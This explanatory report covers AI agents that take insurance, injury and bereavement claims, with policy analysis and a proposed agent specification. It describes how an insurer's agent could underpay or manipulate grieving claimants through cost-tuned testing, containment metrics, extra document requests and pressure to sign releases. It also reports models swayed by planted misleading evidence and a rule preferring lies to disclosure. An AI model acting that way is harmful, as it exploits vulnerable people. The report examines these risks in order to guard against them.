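# How AI agents should talk with people in grief or crisis about money they are owed

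## Claims after a death, disaster or injury, and the AI agents that now take them

A claim is a request for money under an insurance policy, from a dead person's bank account or pension, or from whoever caused an injury. The claimant is the person who asks, such as the owner of a flooded house, a widow whose husband named her on his life policy, or a cyclist hit by a car. The payer is the organisation that owes or may owe the money, usually an insurer but sometimes a bank, a pension fund or a public body. Claimants tend to get in touch soon after the event, when they may be grieving, hurt or without a home, and few have much experience of claiming. Payers do not always make claiming easier. *Bereaved families need support, not a battle with paperwork* (2026), a notice from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reported delays and confusing communications at investment firms.

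Insurers now use AI agents in some of these conversations. An AI agent here is a program, built on a large language model, that talks with people by voice or text, looks up their records and carries out the tasks its operator (the business deploying it) allows, such as opening a claim.

### One claim from first notice to payment

Suppose a motorist runs a red light and hits another driver, crumpling her door and hurting her neck. She claims from the motorist's insurer, and her first report of what happened is called the first notice of loss. Life Insurance International cites a 2025 GlobalData survey in which 23.9% of UK customers made this report through the provider's website, 23.5% by phone and 21.8% through an email form.

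The claimant then provides evidence: photographs and a repair estimate for the door, and medical records, bills and perhaps a police report for the neck. The insurer checks that the policy was in force and covers the event, decides who was at fault, looks for signs of fraud and puts a value on the loss. An employee or contractor known as a claims adjuster usually does this work.

The insurer then makes an offer, which the driver can accept, reject or answer with more evidence. If she accepts, the two have a settlement, an agreement on the amount that closes the claim in whole or in part. For the injury, the insurer will normally also want a release, her signed promise not to claim more for the same loss. The insurer then pays. The release is the hardest step to undo, because she has given up the right to ask for more even if her neck gets worse six months later. One accident can produce two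 settlements, because a garage may finish repairing the door in two weeks while a doctor needs months to judge how the neck will heal.

A claim after a death is usually shorter. A relative reports the death and sends the certificate and proof of entitlement. The payer then releases a sum already set by the contract or account balance.

### Fixed, assessed and negotiated sums

How the amount is set affects what a persuasive agent could do to a claimant. A life policy or a deceased person's account is a fixed sum, so the payer may dispute whether it owes the money, but the amount is not negotiable. The Irish bank AIB lets relatives report a death by form, letter, phone or branch visit, and its guide explains how to release money for the funeral. Persuasion cannot reduce a fixed sum, but it can lead a tired claimant to delay or abandon the claim, and it can influence where the money goes afterwards.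 Wells Fargo, a large US bank, set up an Estate Care Centre that uses linked computer systems and AI so that families don't have to report a death to each department separately. Computer Weekly reports that the bank's net promoter score among bereaved relatives, a measure of customer satisfaction, rose from below zero to over 60. The centre's head also credits the project with helping the bank to retain assets, and some relatives moved their own accounts there. Good service may be the only reason, but a payer can still have money at stake in a conversation about a fixed sum.

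A policy covering fire or flood damage promises to make good the loss, but someone has to estimate what that costs, and estimates vary widely. According to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), the software company Finch compared insurers' estimates with those of public adjusters, who value losses on behalf of policyholders, and found an average difference of nearly 50% in a sample of claims. Finch sells to public adjusters, and its sample may well lean towards disputed cases. Even if the gap is much smaller, a claimant whom an agent has soothed or hurried could be harmed by leaving items off the inventory, accepting a low estimate, or taking cash in place of repairs.

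Compensation for an injury is negotiated. Bills and lost wages set a minimum, but pain has no standard value, so the two sides argue until they agree on an amount. Persuasion therefore affects how much the claimant receives, and signing a release makes that amount final. Joshua Schwadron, founder of the claims company Mighty, told Morgan (2026), in *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?*, that an insurer facing a claimant without a lawyer is "a repeat defendant who knows the tricks of the trade". Schwadron sells a remedy for that imbalance, but it is hard to dispute that insurers have more experience than these claimants.

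### Live systems, step by step

Insurers have automated the first report of a loss more than any other stage of a claim. In February 2026, Travelers, a large US insurer, launched a voice agent for customers reporting car damage. The agent answers questions about the policy, collects the details and submits the claim. Travelers says it also helps customers "make an informed decision about filing a claim", so it can influence whether they file one. Customers then move to a digital service to upload photos, start an appraisal, schedule repairs and reserve a rental car, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). Callers can ask for a live specialist at any point.

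The service began in eight states and went nationwide within two months. OpenAI (2026), whose models power it, reports in a customer story on Travelers that 85 to 90% of customers who use the assistant complete their filing through it. This is good evidence that people can report car damage to an AI agent, but the figure comes from a supplier and measures only completed forms, not what those customers later received. The service does not take injury or death claims. Hippo, a US home insurer, has announced a similar conversational agent that takes first reports of home damage at any hour, and Claims Journal's *Hippo Announces Rollout of AI-Driven Claims Workflow* (2026) notes that adjusters still handle complex cases.

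Other agents answer questions about claims already under way. Sammons Financial Group, a US life insurer and annuity provider, runs a voice agent that verifies callers, tells them the status of a case or the value of a policy, and passes all other questions to staff. A caller who mentions an "illness claim" is told its status. *Sammons Financial Group gives callers on-demand account support with Agentforce* (2026), published by the agent's vendor, Salesforce, reports that the agent resolves 60% of its calls without a representative. It handles about 1,000 calls a week, which is under 3% of the two million service calls Sammons receives each year.

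The 23,000 representatives of Allstate, another large US insurer, send claimants about 50,000 messages a day. By February 2025, OpenAI's models were drafting most of these messages, and claims staff were checking the drafts for accuracy. The company's chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, said the drafts were clearer and more empathetic than what people had written before. One human-written message referred to a "UPP inventory list", which the AI version spelled out as "Unscheduled Personal Property". InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* (2025) adds that Allstate's press office later tried to have his remarks removed and declined to say whether they were accurate. The company has since launched a customer service agent, Ask Allstate. *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that a personal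 assistant that can handle transactions for customers is planned for early 2027.

Allianz has automated assessment, but only for a very small kind of loss. Its Project Nemo, live in Australia since July 2025, handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. It uses seven agents. One plans the workflow, another monitors data security, and the rest check the cover, match the claim to a recorded weather event, look for fraud, calculate the payment and write an audit summary. A person then reads the summary and decides whether to pay. The steps before this human review take less than five minutes, and Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. The company is exploring the same design for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. Food spoilage is an easy case for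 automated assessment because the weather record settles most of the factual question and the cap limits the size of any error.

On larger claims, AI mostly assists the adjuster in the background. CLARA Analytics sells a team of agents that follows each serious injury or workers' compensation claim from first notice to resolution, and the company says adjusters keep control of decisions. Shift Technology, a rival supplier, says early users of its claims product report 3% lower claims losses and 30% faster handling. Claims losses are largely what an insurer pays out, so they could fall because the insurer catches more fraud and mistakes or because it pays honest claimants less. Claims Journal gives no breakdown. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* summarises surveys by US state regulators, which found that 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers use AI,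 plan to use it or plan to explore it. Current uses include estimating a claim's final settlement value.

### Plans that are not yet live

Insurance Australia Group (IAG) was still designing its AI agent when the project became public in July 2026, although it often appears in lists of insurers that have AI voice agents. IAG intends to use OpenAI Presence, a product for building customer service agents. A company using Presence gives the agent one job, such as supporting insurance claims, and only the knowledge and system access the job needs. The company sets rules for what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over, and tests it in simulated conversations before launch. After launch, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analyzes live calls and proposes changes for staff to test and approve.

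OpenAI (2026) reports in its announcement of Presence that the system resolves, without human help, 75% of the issues reaching OpenAI's own English-language phone line. The improvement process cut handovers to a person by 15 percentage points in ten days. These results show how quickly an operator can change how often an agent passes callers on, but they come from a technology company's support line and are weak evidence about calls from people who have lost a home.

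IAG's accounts of its aim differ slightly. Its retail chief executive said the initial focus would be high-volume natural disasters. In iTnews's *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response*, a spokesperson said agents would take simple claims unrelated to a disaster so that specialists could reach disaster victims sooner. The two statements are compatible if the agents shorten the queue during a disaster without speaking to the victims, which would be the more cautious design. IAG aimed to begin between July and December 2026.

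Health & Protection reported that Aviva, a British insurer, had told investors a virtual agent would take simple claims calls "from beginning to end" by the summer of 2026. Insurance Times later quoted the company as saying the claims agent would arrive "later in the year".

### Death claims and negotiation

No named insurer or bank appears to have announced a conversational agent that takes a death claim from start to finish. Life insurers have so far mainly introduced better forms and faster paperwork. Pan-American Life's online portal for beneficiaries of its US policies runs on a platform from the reinsurer Swiss Re. Swiss Re says the system adapts its questions to earlier answers, works out which documents the claim requires and sends reminders. Transamerica expects a first rollout of the same platform by the end of 2026. In *Trust, technology and the future of claims*, Pan-American's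 chief claims officer, Monzon (2026), welcomes automated document review because it can bring beneficiaries their money sooner, but argues that a person must remain answerable for each outcome.

Suppliers disagree about how much of the work after a death AI agents should handle. Inbenta's *Agentic AI for Life Insurance* (2026) offers AI agents for calls about death claims as well as routine calls. Sonant AI, which sells AI receptionists to insurance agencies, advises leaving claims after a death to a licensed human agent. Maisa's *Deceased Account Processing* describes an unnamed bank that automated the whole process, from checking documents to notifying the family.

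AI agents now negotiate claims, and in the clearest case the agent acts for the claimant. Mighty's agent collects the accident report and medical records, estimates what the claim is worth, sends the insurer a demand and negotiates the settlement. Mighty charges the claimant nothing, and the agent refers cases it cannot settle to a lawyer. Schwadron expects insurers to pay lower settlements but claimants to keep more, because a lawyer would take 33 to 40%. For example, a claimant who pays a lawyer a third of a $15,000 settlement keeps $10,000, so a $12,000 settlement with no fee is better. But if the lawyer would have won $20,000, the claimant would have kept about $13,300, which is more than the agent's $12,000.

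There is less evidence about AI agents working for payers. Schwadron told Morgan that insurers often send a notice that an AI agent may have generated their responses. Such a notice shows that AI helps write the replies, but not who chose the figure. Salient says that *Flyn*, its agent for written-off cars, also manages settlement negotiations and "represents your interests", meaning those of the business that buys it.

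### The case for automation, and what policyholders say they want

The strongest argument for these agents is that they reduce waiting. A catastrophe can bring Travelers more than 100,000 claims within days, and no insurer can keep enough staff idle to answer them all at once. Before Nemo, a spoiled-food claim at Allianz could take four days or more because staff were busy with worse losses from the same storm. At Sammons, someone with an urgent claim used to wait behind people checking a balance. Software also answers at night, when a newly bereaved person may be awake and a call centre closed. The Sammons agent took more than 180 night and weekend calls in its first two weeks. Its replies also stay patient. Jeevanjee said that Allstate's human staff "would get frustrated", whereas the AI drafts gave customers the benefit of the doubt.

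In surveys, most policyholders still want a person to handle their claim, though nearly all such surveys are commissioned by companies that sell to the insurance industry. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults commissioned by KPMG (2026), which advises insurers, 90% called human interaction important in claims handling, 64% wanted mainly human handling, and 5% were very confident that technology alone would reach a fair and accurate settlement, though 36% would accept a fully automated process in return for lower premiums. *Consumer Support for AI in P&C Insurance Nearly Doubles in 2026* (2026), from the insurance software company Insurity, reports that US support for insurers' use of AI rose from 20% to 39% in a year, but that only 22% of respondents would be comfortable with AI filing a claim for them. Hi Marley, which sells a messaging platform to insurers, put trust in filing a claim with AI at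 45%, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers are bullish on AI, but policyholders want a human on standby* (2026).

A survey for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, found more favourable views. In *Gen AI in the Insurance Customer Journey*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) report that 37% of 6,000 customers in six countries favoured insurers using generative AI with customers and 47% were neutral. They concede that acceptance may be inflated because respondents first had to pass a test question on what generative AI is. Even in this group, nearly 40% worried about the lack of a human touch.

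Insurity's 22% is far below the 85 to 90% of Travelers customers who finish their filing with the assistant. Part of the gap comes from the question Insurity asked, since letting software file a claim for you is a bigger step than answering its questions on the phone. People also often accept in practice what they dislike in the abstract, particularly when the alternative is waiting in a queue. But the Travelers callers were reporting damaged cars, and KPMG, Insurity and the Geneva Association surveyed adults or customers in general, few of whom had probably been recently bereaved or injured.

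## Deciding whose interests the agent serves

An insurer writes the instructions for its claims agent, and the claimant normally never sees them. If those instructions lead to a low estimate or an abandoned claim, the insurer keeps the money. Human adjusters have the same conflict of interest because the insurer pays them, but some will go out of their way for a widow or a family living in a hotel. An AI agent applies the same instructions to every caller, so even a small bias in those instructions affects every claimant. Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, reports that the US insurer Guardian Life will use one supplier's agents for about a million benefit calls a year, as well as for payments and claim checks.

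The industry's language tends to hide the conflict. Rabb (2026), in *For Carriers, AI Can Now Mean Hyper-Personalized Customer Service, Leaders Say*, likens the future of property insurance to "a devoted personal assistant for the policyholder". That may fairly describe an agent that books a rental car or follows up with a roofer, but it is misleading when the conversation turns to what the loss is worth. A devoted assistant would argue for the highest figure the policy supports, and the insurer has no reason to build one that does.

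The insurer and the claimant share some interests. An insurer that underpays risks complaints, fines and lost renewals. It also has a legitimate reason to resist inflated claims, since other customers pay for them through their premiums. The overlap is greatest for a policyholder who may renew, and smallest for someone like the driver with the crumpled door, who never chose the other motorist's insurer and will probably never deal with it again.

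### How a cost target becomes an underpayment

Insurers buy claims agents partly to save money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes the first report of a loss as both a cost center and a flashpoint for customers. IBM promotes claims agents to insurers by saying they shorten the process, lower the cost per claim and reduce "leakage", the industry's term for money lost through poor claims handling, usually by paying too much. None of these goals is improper, but while an insurer knows what a claim cost on the day it closes, it has no record of an item the claimant forgot to mention.

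Suppose an insurer tests two versions of an AI agent that takes flood claims, on 10,000 claims each. After listing the ruined furniture, version A asks whether anything in the loft, shed or garage got wet. The question adds a minute to the call and £150 to the average claim, because some people then remember a lawnmower or a box of tools. Version B doesn't ask. The insurer compares the two on call length and average cost, sees that B does better on both, and adopts it. It will now pay £1.5 million less on every 10,000 claims, all for losses that the policies covered, although nobody told the agent to underpay. People who are exhausted or grieving probably lose the most, since they are the least likely to produce a full list without help.

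The containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a person, has a similar flaw. It counts a claimant who gave up the same as one who got everything she needed, so an agent that makes staff slightly harder to reach will score better. Handovers on OpenAI's own support line fell rapidly, which may mean that the agent got better at solving problems, but they would also have fallen if more callers had hung up in frustration.

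Requests for documents can also reduce payments. According to PYMNTS, many of the new systems can send these requests automatically. Each request costs the insurer almost nothing, but the claimant may spend an evening searching a dead husband's desk. If some claimants never reply, the insurer's average costs fall, so an insurer that tunes its agent to cut costs will tend to keep the extra request even if nobody needed the document.

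An insurer can correct for this by auditing closed claims for underpayment as carefully as for overpayment, and judging the agent on how close each payment came to the right amount. IBM itself advises insurers to work from "clear constraints" instead of "broad efficiency goals". Rewarding the agent only for customer satisfaction would encourage overpayment, because the easiest way to please a claimant is to approve everything.

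### What OpenAI lets an operator do

The company that makes the underlying model sets some limits on what an insurer can instruct the model to do. OpenAI, whose models Travelers already uses for claims calls, publishes its limits in the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can change, then the developer's instructions ("developer" is OpenAI's term for the operator), then the user's requests. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. In a claims call the insurer is the developer and the claimant is the user, so the insurer's instructions prevail when the two conflict, unless a root or system rule applies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the result as a small set of fixed rules alongside a larger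 set of defaults.

By default, the model should not make untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent would break this honesty rule if it knew a policy covered hotel bills but didn't say so when a flooded-out family asked what help they could get. But the rule has only user-level authority, so a developer can override it with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company tells a chatbot called Fred to conceal which model it runs on, and OpenAI treats Fred's reply that it isn't sure as correct. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may violate its usage policies. A claimant's protection against a dishonest operator therefore depends partly on OpenAI noticing the breach, not only on the model refusing.

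The word "explicit" still matters because a developer cannot switch off honesty by implication. An instruction to keep claims costs down does not permit the model to misdescribe the cover. An insurer that wanted the agent to lie would have to put that instruction in writing, where a regulator or a court could later find it. This helps prevent deliberate deception, but it does not address the unasked question in the flood example, where the agent tells no lie and conceals nothing it knows.

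Operators cannot override some limits. OpenAI gives legal compliance system-level authority, so an insurer cannot instruct the model to ignore the rules on claims. Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. An insurer whose agent regularly produced incomplete claims would struggle to show that it had complied. The duty probably offers less protection to an injured third party, who is not the insurer's customer. In the United States, each state regulates claims practices, so a national insurer needs instructions that satisfy every state's rules. But a model can only comply with legal limits it can detect, and a single call contains no evidence that average payments are falling.

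OpenAI also commits, across all uses of its models, not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". Using someone's grief to obtain a signature seems to fall under that principle, although the document's detailed rule on targeted manipulation deals only with political views. Another rule forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda "of its own", which does not clearly cover one supplied by the insurer. The more concrete root rule on side effects requires the model to minimise irreversible consequences, and a signed release is a plain example.

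OpenAI argues for giving developers so much freedom on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument is reasonable for a recipe app but much weaker for insurance claims, because a policyholder cannot change insurer after a flood, and someone injured by a policyholder never chose the insurer. Reviews and renewals put some pressure on insurers, but most people claim too rarely to compare insurers' service.

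Confidential instructions create a further problem. Suppose the insurer tells its agent that it can offer up to £12,000, and the claimant asks whether £9,000 is the most the company will pay. When a straight answer would reveal information the model must protect, OpenAI prefers that the model refuse to answer rather than lie, but it prefers a lie to disclosure. The simplest solution is for the insurer not to tell the agent the limit.

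OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new material on teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and being clear about capabilities and limits, but mention no change to what developers may override. OpenAI concedes in the 2025 text that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so an insurer has to test whether the limits on overrides hold in its own agent before relying on them.

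### A neutral agent

Even when its agent has limits, the insurer still controls it. An alternative is an agent that works for neither side. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested one in January 2026 on 344 adults in the United States, who bargained in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer ran a small business. In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, invited each to say in confidence what they wanted, and drafted a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

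The agent waits until after the deal because private information is then safer to share. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline while they negotiate the price, since the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, she can reveal it, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Neither can lose by listening to the new proposal, because the old agreement stands if either rejects it.

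Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and they also thought it fairer. Older software that calculated better deals from preferences stated in advance did much worse. In an earlier study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose agreement could be improved ended up with a better one. That software required the parties to reopen their talks, while the new agent needed only a short interview and a yes or no.

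The revised agreements kept the same price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. The agent added terms about payment dates, transfer costs, guarantees and paperwork, which most pairs had left out. In a flood claim, a neutral agent could similarly add an early part-payment, a start date for the builder or a right to reopen the claim if hidden damp appears. But a claimant who had accepted £8,000 for a £12,000 loss might still receive £8,000 and feel better about it. Higher satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a neutral agent protects people from underpayment.

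The experiment was also very different from a real claim. Participants could earn at most $6 each and had suffered no loss. The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. They also review a legal dispute over whether a profit-making company can be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once. They reply that their agent served two people in a single transaction and made no money from what it learned. A commercial service for insurance claims would find it harder to give that answer, because the insurer would probably choose it and pay for it, and would come back with thousands more cases, while most claimants would use it once.

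### The claimant's own agent

A claimant can instead bring her own agent, as people who use Mighty already do. Guardian Life's technology chief warns that AI agents already phone insurers, according to Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026). Some insurers have begun to let shoppers' agents collect quotes and compare premiums on conditions the insurers set, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). An insurer that accepts a customer's agent when she buys a policy will find it awkward to refuse the same agent when she makes a claim.

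Such an agent has to keep the claimant's secrets and withstand pressure from the other side. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built a test of both abilities from 10,298 artificial examples, including cases of bargaining, redress and financial advice. To test secrecy, they give a model a task and some private facts about the person it represents. A second model plays the other side, reads the reply and tries to reconstruct those facts. Each fact has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm its disclosure could do, and a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the opponent recovered it. The leakage score is the weighted average:

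leakage = sum of (weight × recovery) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a claimant has told her agent that her hotel money runs out on Friday (weight 3), that she has no lawyer (weight 2) and that she would settle for £9,000 (weight 3). The agent writes to the insurer that she needs a decision this week because of her hotel bill. The insurer learns the first fact (scored 1), half-guesses the second (0.33) and learns nothing of the third (0). Leakage is then (3 + 0.66 + 0) ÷ 8, or about 46%. The agent could have asked for a decision this week without mentioning the hotel bill. Huang and colleagues found that their trained models typically fail by making a legitimate request and then adding a supporting fact that nobody asked for.

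Without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% for leakage on this measure and GPT-5.5 scored 19%. Both models have since been superseded. Small open models did far worse, at 37 to 58%. Huang and colleagues then trained three of the small models against an opponent, rewarding progress on the task and subtracting half the leakage score. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage fell from 37% to 6%, and its task score rose slightly, so it had not reduced leakage simply by saying nothing. Telling models to think about loyalty was less reliable. It halved Llama's leakage, made almost no difference to another small model and made Claude Opus 4.8 slightly worse.

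The other half of the test measured how well the models resisted manipulation. They had to choose the best option for their client after someone had planted misleading material in the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. In some of the financial cases, GPT-5.5 changed its advice in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. An agent with that weakness could advise a claimant to accept a poor offer because the insurer wrote that it would expire that night.

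A model could also protect secrets by lying. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. But they left out cases where the law or an institution requires disclosure, which are common in insurance claims. A claimant may have to tell the insurer about an earlier neck injury, and an agent that kept the injury secret to help her bargain could make her lose the claim. A claimant's agent needs a separate rule listing what it must disclose.

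Insurers could use the same training. An agent loyal to the insurer would keep the company's settlement range to itself, and it might treat a desperate request for speed as pressure to resist. If both sides send agents, the outcome may depend on which agent is better, and insurers have more money and more past claims to learn from. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which language models conceded on trades where people would have held out, which is worrying in an agent that represents an injured person. They also cite a study of more than 200 people in which participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results when an agent negotiated for them. Someone who has just lost a parent may be more willing than most to delegate.

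For an undisputed fixed sum, such as a life insurance payout, the insurer's own agent with firm limits is probably enough, because the claimant mostly needs speed and clear information. For an injury claim, the claimant needs someone on her side, a person or an agent of her own, before she considers signing a release. Flood and fire claims fall in between. The insurer's agent can safely collect the facts as long as it has no part in setting the payout. A neutral agent could help with the remaining terms once the claimant has had independent advice on the amount.

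### A specification for one claims agent

A home insurer, for example, might use an agent to answer calls from its policyholders after a flood. The agent records the damage, explains the cover and arranges urgent help, but does not negotiate. The insurer could write the agent's instructions as follows.

| Part of the specification | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Main aim | Help the policyholder report every loss that the policy may cover, and explain what happens next. |
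| Whom the agent represents | Say at the start that you are an AI agent acting for the insurer. Never claim to be independent or on the claimant's side. |
| Forbidden aims | Do not try to reduce the payment, shorten the call, discourage a claim or avoid a handover. |
| Honesty | Do not misstate the policy. If you know of cover that fits what the claimant describes, mention it without waiting for a question. |
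| Allowed without approval | Read the policy and claim record, open the claim, add items, book a surveyor, and pay up to £1,000 for emergency accommodation. |
| Needs a person's decision | Any valuation, cash settlement, refusal, reduction or suspicion of fraud. |
| No access | The insurer's settlement range, its estimate of the final cost, and any tool for sending or recording a release. |
| Private circumstances | Use details of debt, illness or bereavement to arrange help. Do not pass them to the staff who value the claim unless the policy makes them relevant. |
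| Requests for documents | Ask only for items on the approved list for this type of claim, and say why the insurer needs each one. |
| Outside help | Explain how to complain or get independent advice if the claimant asks or disagrees. Accept calls from a representative she has authorised, including an AI agent. |

The table includes a row on private circumstances because claimants may tell a machine more than they would tell an adjuster. Yang and Nyarko review mixed evidence. In some studies people disclosed more when they believed the interviewer was an AI, while another found no difference. Either way, a woman who explains that she can't pay next month's rent has shown the insurer that she might accept a low offer. The agent needs that information to find her somewhere to stay, but the person valuing her kitchen doesn't need it.

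The insurer should enforce the access limits in its software as well as in the written instructions, because an agent cannot reveal a settlement range it has never seen or obtain a release if it has no way to send one. The forbidden aims also have to apply to the staff and software that adjust the agent after launch. If a team can still choose between two versions of the agent by average claim cost, the question about the shed will disappear even if the specification stays the same.

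## What vulnerability guidance asks of firms, and what it has changed

UK regulation limits how an insurer can write such a specification. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance on vulnerable customers, FG21/1, in February 2021, and the Consumer Duty followed in July 2023. Both apply to a claims call whether a person or an AI agent answers it. Since then, many firms have rewritten their policies and trained their staff, but the evidence that vulnerable customers now do better is much weaker.

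### The 2021 guidance

FG21/1 defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances put them at unusual risk of harm, especially when a firm fails to take proper care. Lorikeet, which sells AI customer support, gives prospective buyers the same definition in its *AI support UK financial services guide*. Under this definition, the risk depends partly on how the firm behaves. For example, a widow may manage her affairs well until her husband's bank tells her to bring his original death certificate to a branch 40 miles away.

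The FCA groups the relevant circumstances under four "drivers": health, life events, resilience and capability. Health includes illness and disability, and life events include bereavement and losing a job. Resilience is the ability to absorb a financial or emotional shock. Capability means knowledge of money, confidence in handling it, and skills such as reading or using a computer. Nearly everyone who claims after a death, a flood or a serious injury has just had a life event, so an insurer learns very little from the label alone. It helps more to know that a claimant is deaf, has no savings or has never filled in an insurance form.

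People with several drivers of vulnerability have the most trouble with customer service calls. In the 2024 edition of Financial Lives, the FCA's large survey of UK adults, at least 51% of those with all four drivers found these calls difficult and confusing because of a health condition, compared with 16% of those with two drivers, 7% with one and 3% with none. The question exaggerates the contrast because it counts only difficulty caused by a health condition, and everyone with all four drivers has poor health, while many people in the other groups do not. It is still plausible that a call is harder for someone who is ill, bereaved and short of money at the same time.

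The central standard in FG21/1 is that vulnerable customers should experience outcomes as good as those of other customers, which can require firms to treat them differently. Suppose an insurer sends the same eight-page form to two widowers who are each owed £50,000. One returns it in a week. The other has dyslexia, puts it in a drawer and gets his money four months later. The insurer treated both men the same but fell short of the standard, which it could have met by offering to take the second man's answers over the phone.

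Under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) guidance on vulnerable customers, FG21/1, firms should train frontline staff to recognise vulnerability, make it easy for customers to disclose a need, record the need so that nobody has to explain it twice, and tell customers about specialist help. TetraLogical's *Financial Conduct Authority guidance on supporting vulnerable people* (2026) also recommends FG21/1 to organisations that the FCA does not regulate. For claims, these would include public bodies that pay compensation.

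However, the standard compares customers with one another, so an insurer that underpaid every claimant by a fifth could still meet it.

### What the Consumer Duty added

The Duty closes much of that gap by setting binding rules for how firms treat all retail customers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) lists three general rules: firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The Duty also sets standards for four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. An insurer that knowingly underpaid every flood claim would breach at least the first two rules, even if it underpaid all claimants equally.

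Some of the more detailed rules apply directly to claims. Firms must not put unreasonable barriers in a customer's way at any stage, and the FCA gives the example of a complex claims process that demands paper copies of all the evidence. They must also build in "appropriate friction", meaning steps that give a customer time to understand and weigh the options. A pause before someone signs a release would be one example. Firms must give equally good support to anyone authorised by the customer or by law to run the customer's affairs, such as someone with a power of attorney.

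Firms must also monitor whether different groups of customers get different outcomes from the same product, and act if a group does worse. FG21/1 already advised firms to check on vulnerable customers, but the Duty made the comparison compulsory. This is probably the most important rule for an insurer using an AI agent, because a small bias in the agent's instructions shows up only when someone compares many claims.

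After the Duty took effect, the FCA considered whether FG21/1 was still needed. Firms, consumer organisations and academics said it was, and asked mainly for more case studies. The FCA therefore left the guidance unchanged and added no new requirements, according to its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*.

### The March 2025 review

The fullest evidence on how firms responded comes from the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025). The regulator analysed a voluntary multiple-choice survey of 725 firms, then asked 29 firms in 12 markets how they monitored outcomes. It also obtained information about bereavement and powers of attorney from seven banks and building societies. For other evidence, it surveyed 1,500 consumers, interviewed experts, and used the Financial Lives surveys of 2020, 2022 and 2024.

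In the survey, 88% of firms said they had taken full or strong action to train frontline staff and explain how their roles affect vulnerable customers. More than 85% of firms in retail markets said they had taken significant action to consider these customers when designing products. But only 29% said they tested how a product affected vulnerable customers and whether it met their needs. Firms that volunteer for a regulator's survey may be more interested in the subject than most, so even the 29% could be too high.

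In the follow-up with 29 firms, most could not show that they effectively monitored and acted on outcomes for vulnerable customers. Many relied on data they already had, such as call statistics and training records. Across the wider survey, 79% of firms used complaints data, while 49% used feedback directly from vulnerable customers. Complaints are a poor guide to how well firms handle bereavement claims, because a person too exhausted to chase a payment is unlikely to complain. Among firms offering stockbroking to retail clients, 49% had not identified any vulnerable clients, although a firm with more than a handful of clients almost certainly has some.

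Only four in ten consumers with characteristics of vulnerability had told any financial firm about their circumstances, and 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to. Among those who had told a firm, 74% agreed that the provider then asked the right questions, 58% said it made changes as a result, and 57% felt it cared. Since 58% of four in ten is about 23%, fewer than a quarter of vulnerable consumers both told a firm and saw it change something. The FCA found that firms with mainly digital services had particular difficulty identifying vulnerability and encouraging disclosure. Firms that replace a phone line with an automated agent may face the same difficulty.

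Vulnerable consumers also continued to report worse service. They were more likely than other consumers to get slow responses to enquiries (16% against 11%) and slightly more likely not to get the information they needed (15% against 13%). If the 1,500 respondents divided about equally between the two groups, chance could easily explain the two-point gap but probably not the five-point one. Among consumers who combined poor health, negative life events and low resilience, 32% failed to get the information they needed. Many people claiming after an accident or a death fit that description.

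By July 2026 the FCA's assessment had not changed much. *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* (2026), from Professional Adviser, reports that firms had taken "encouraging steps" but still needed to consider how to serve vulnerable clients.

### How life insurers and banks handle a death

A separate review, the FCA's *Findings of our multi-firm review of life insurers’ bereavement claim process* (2024), used data from 15 life insurers on how long claims took from first contact to payment. Together, these insurers held more than 75% of the protection market.

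| Type of policy | Average time to pay | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Term insurance, which pays if death occurs within a set period | 53 to 122 days at most firms | Larger sums and more checks, often including medical evidence |
| Whole-of-life insurance | Within 53 days at about half the firms | Amounts range from funeral costs to cover for inheritance tax |
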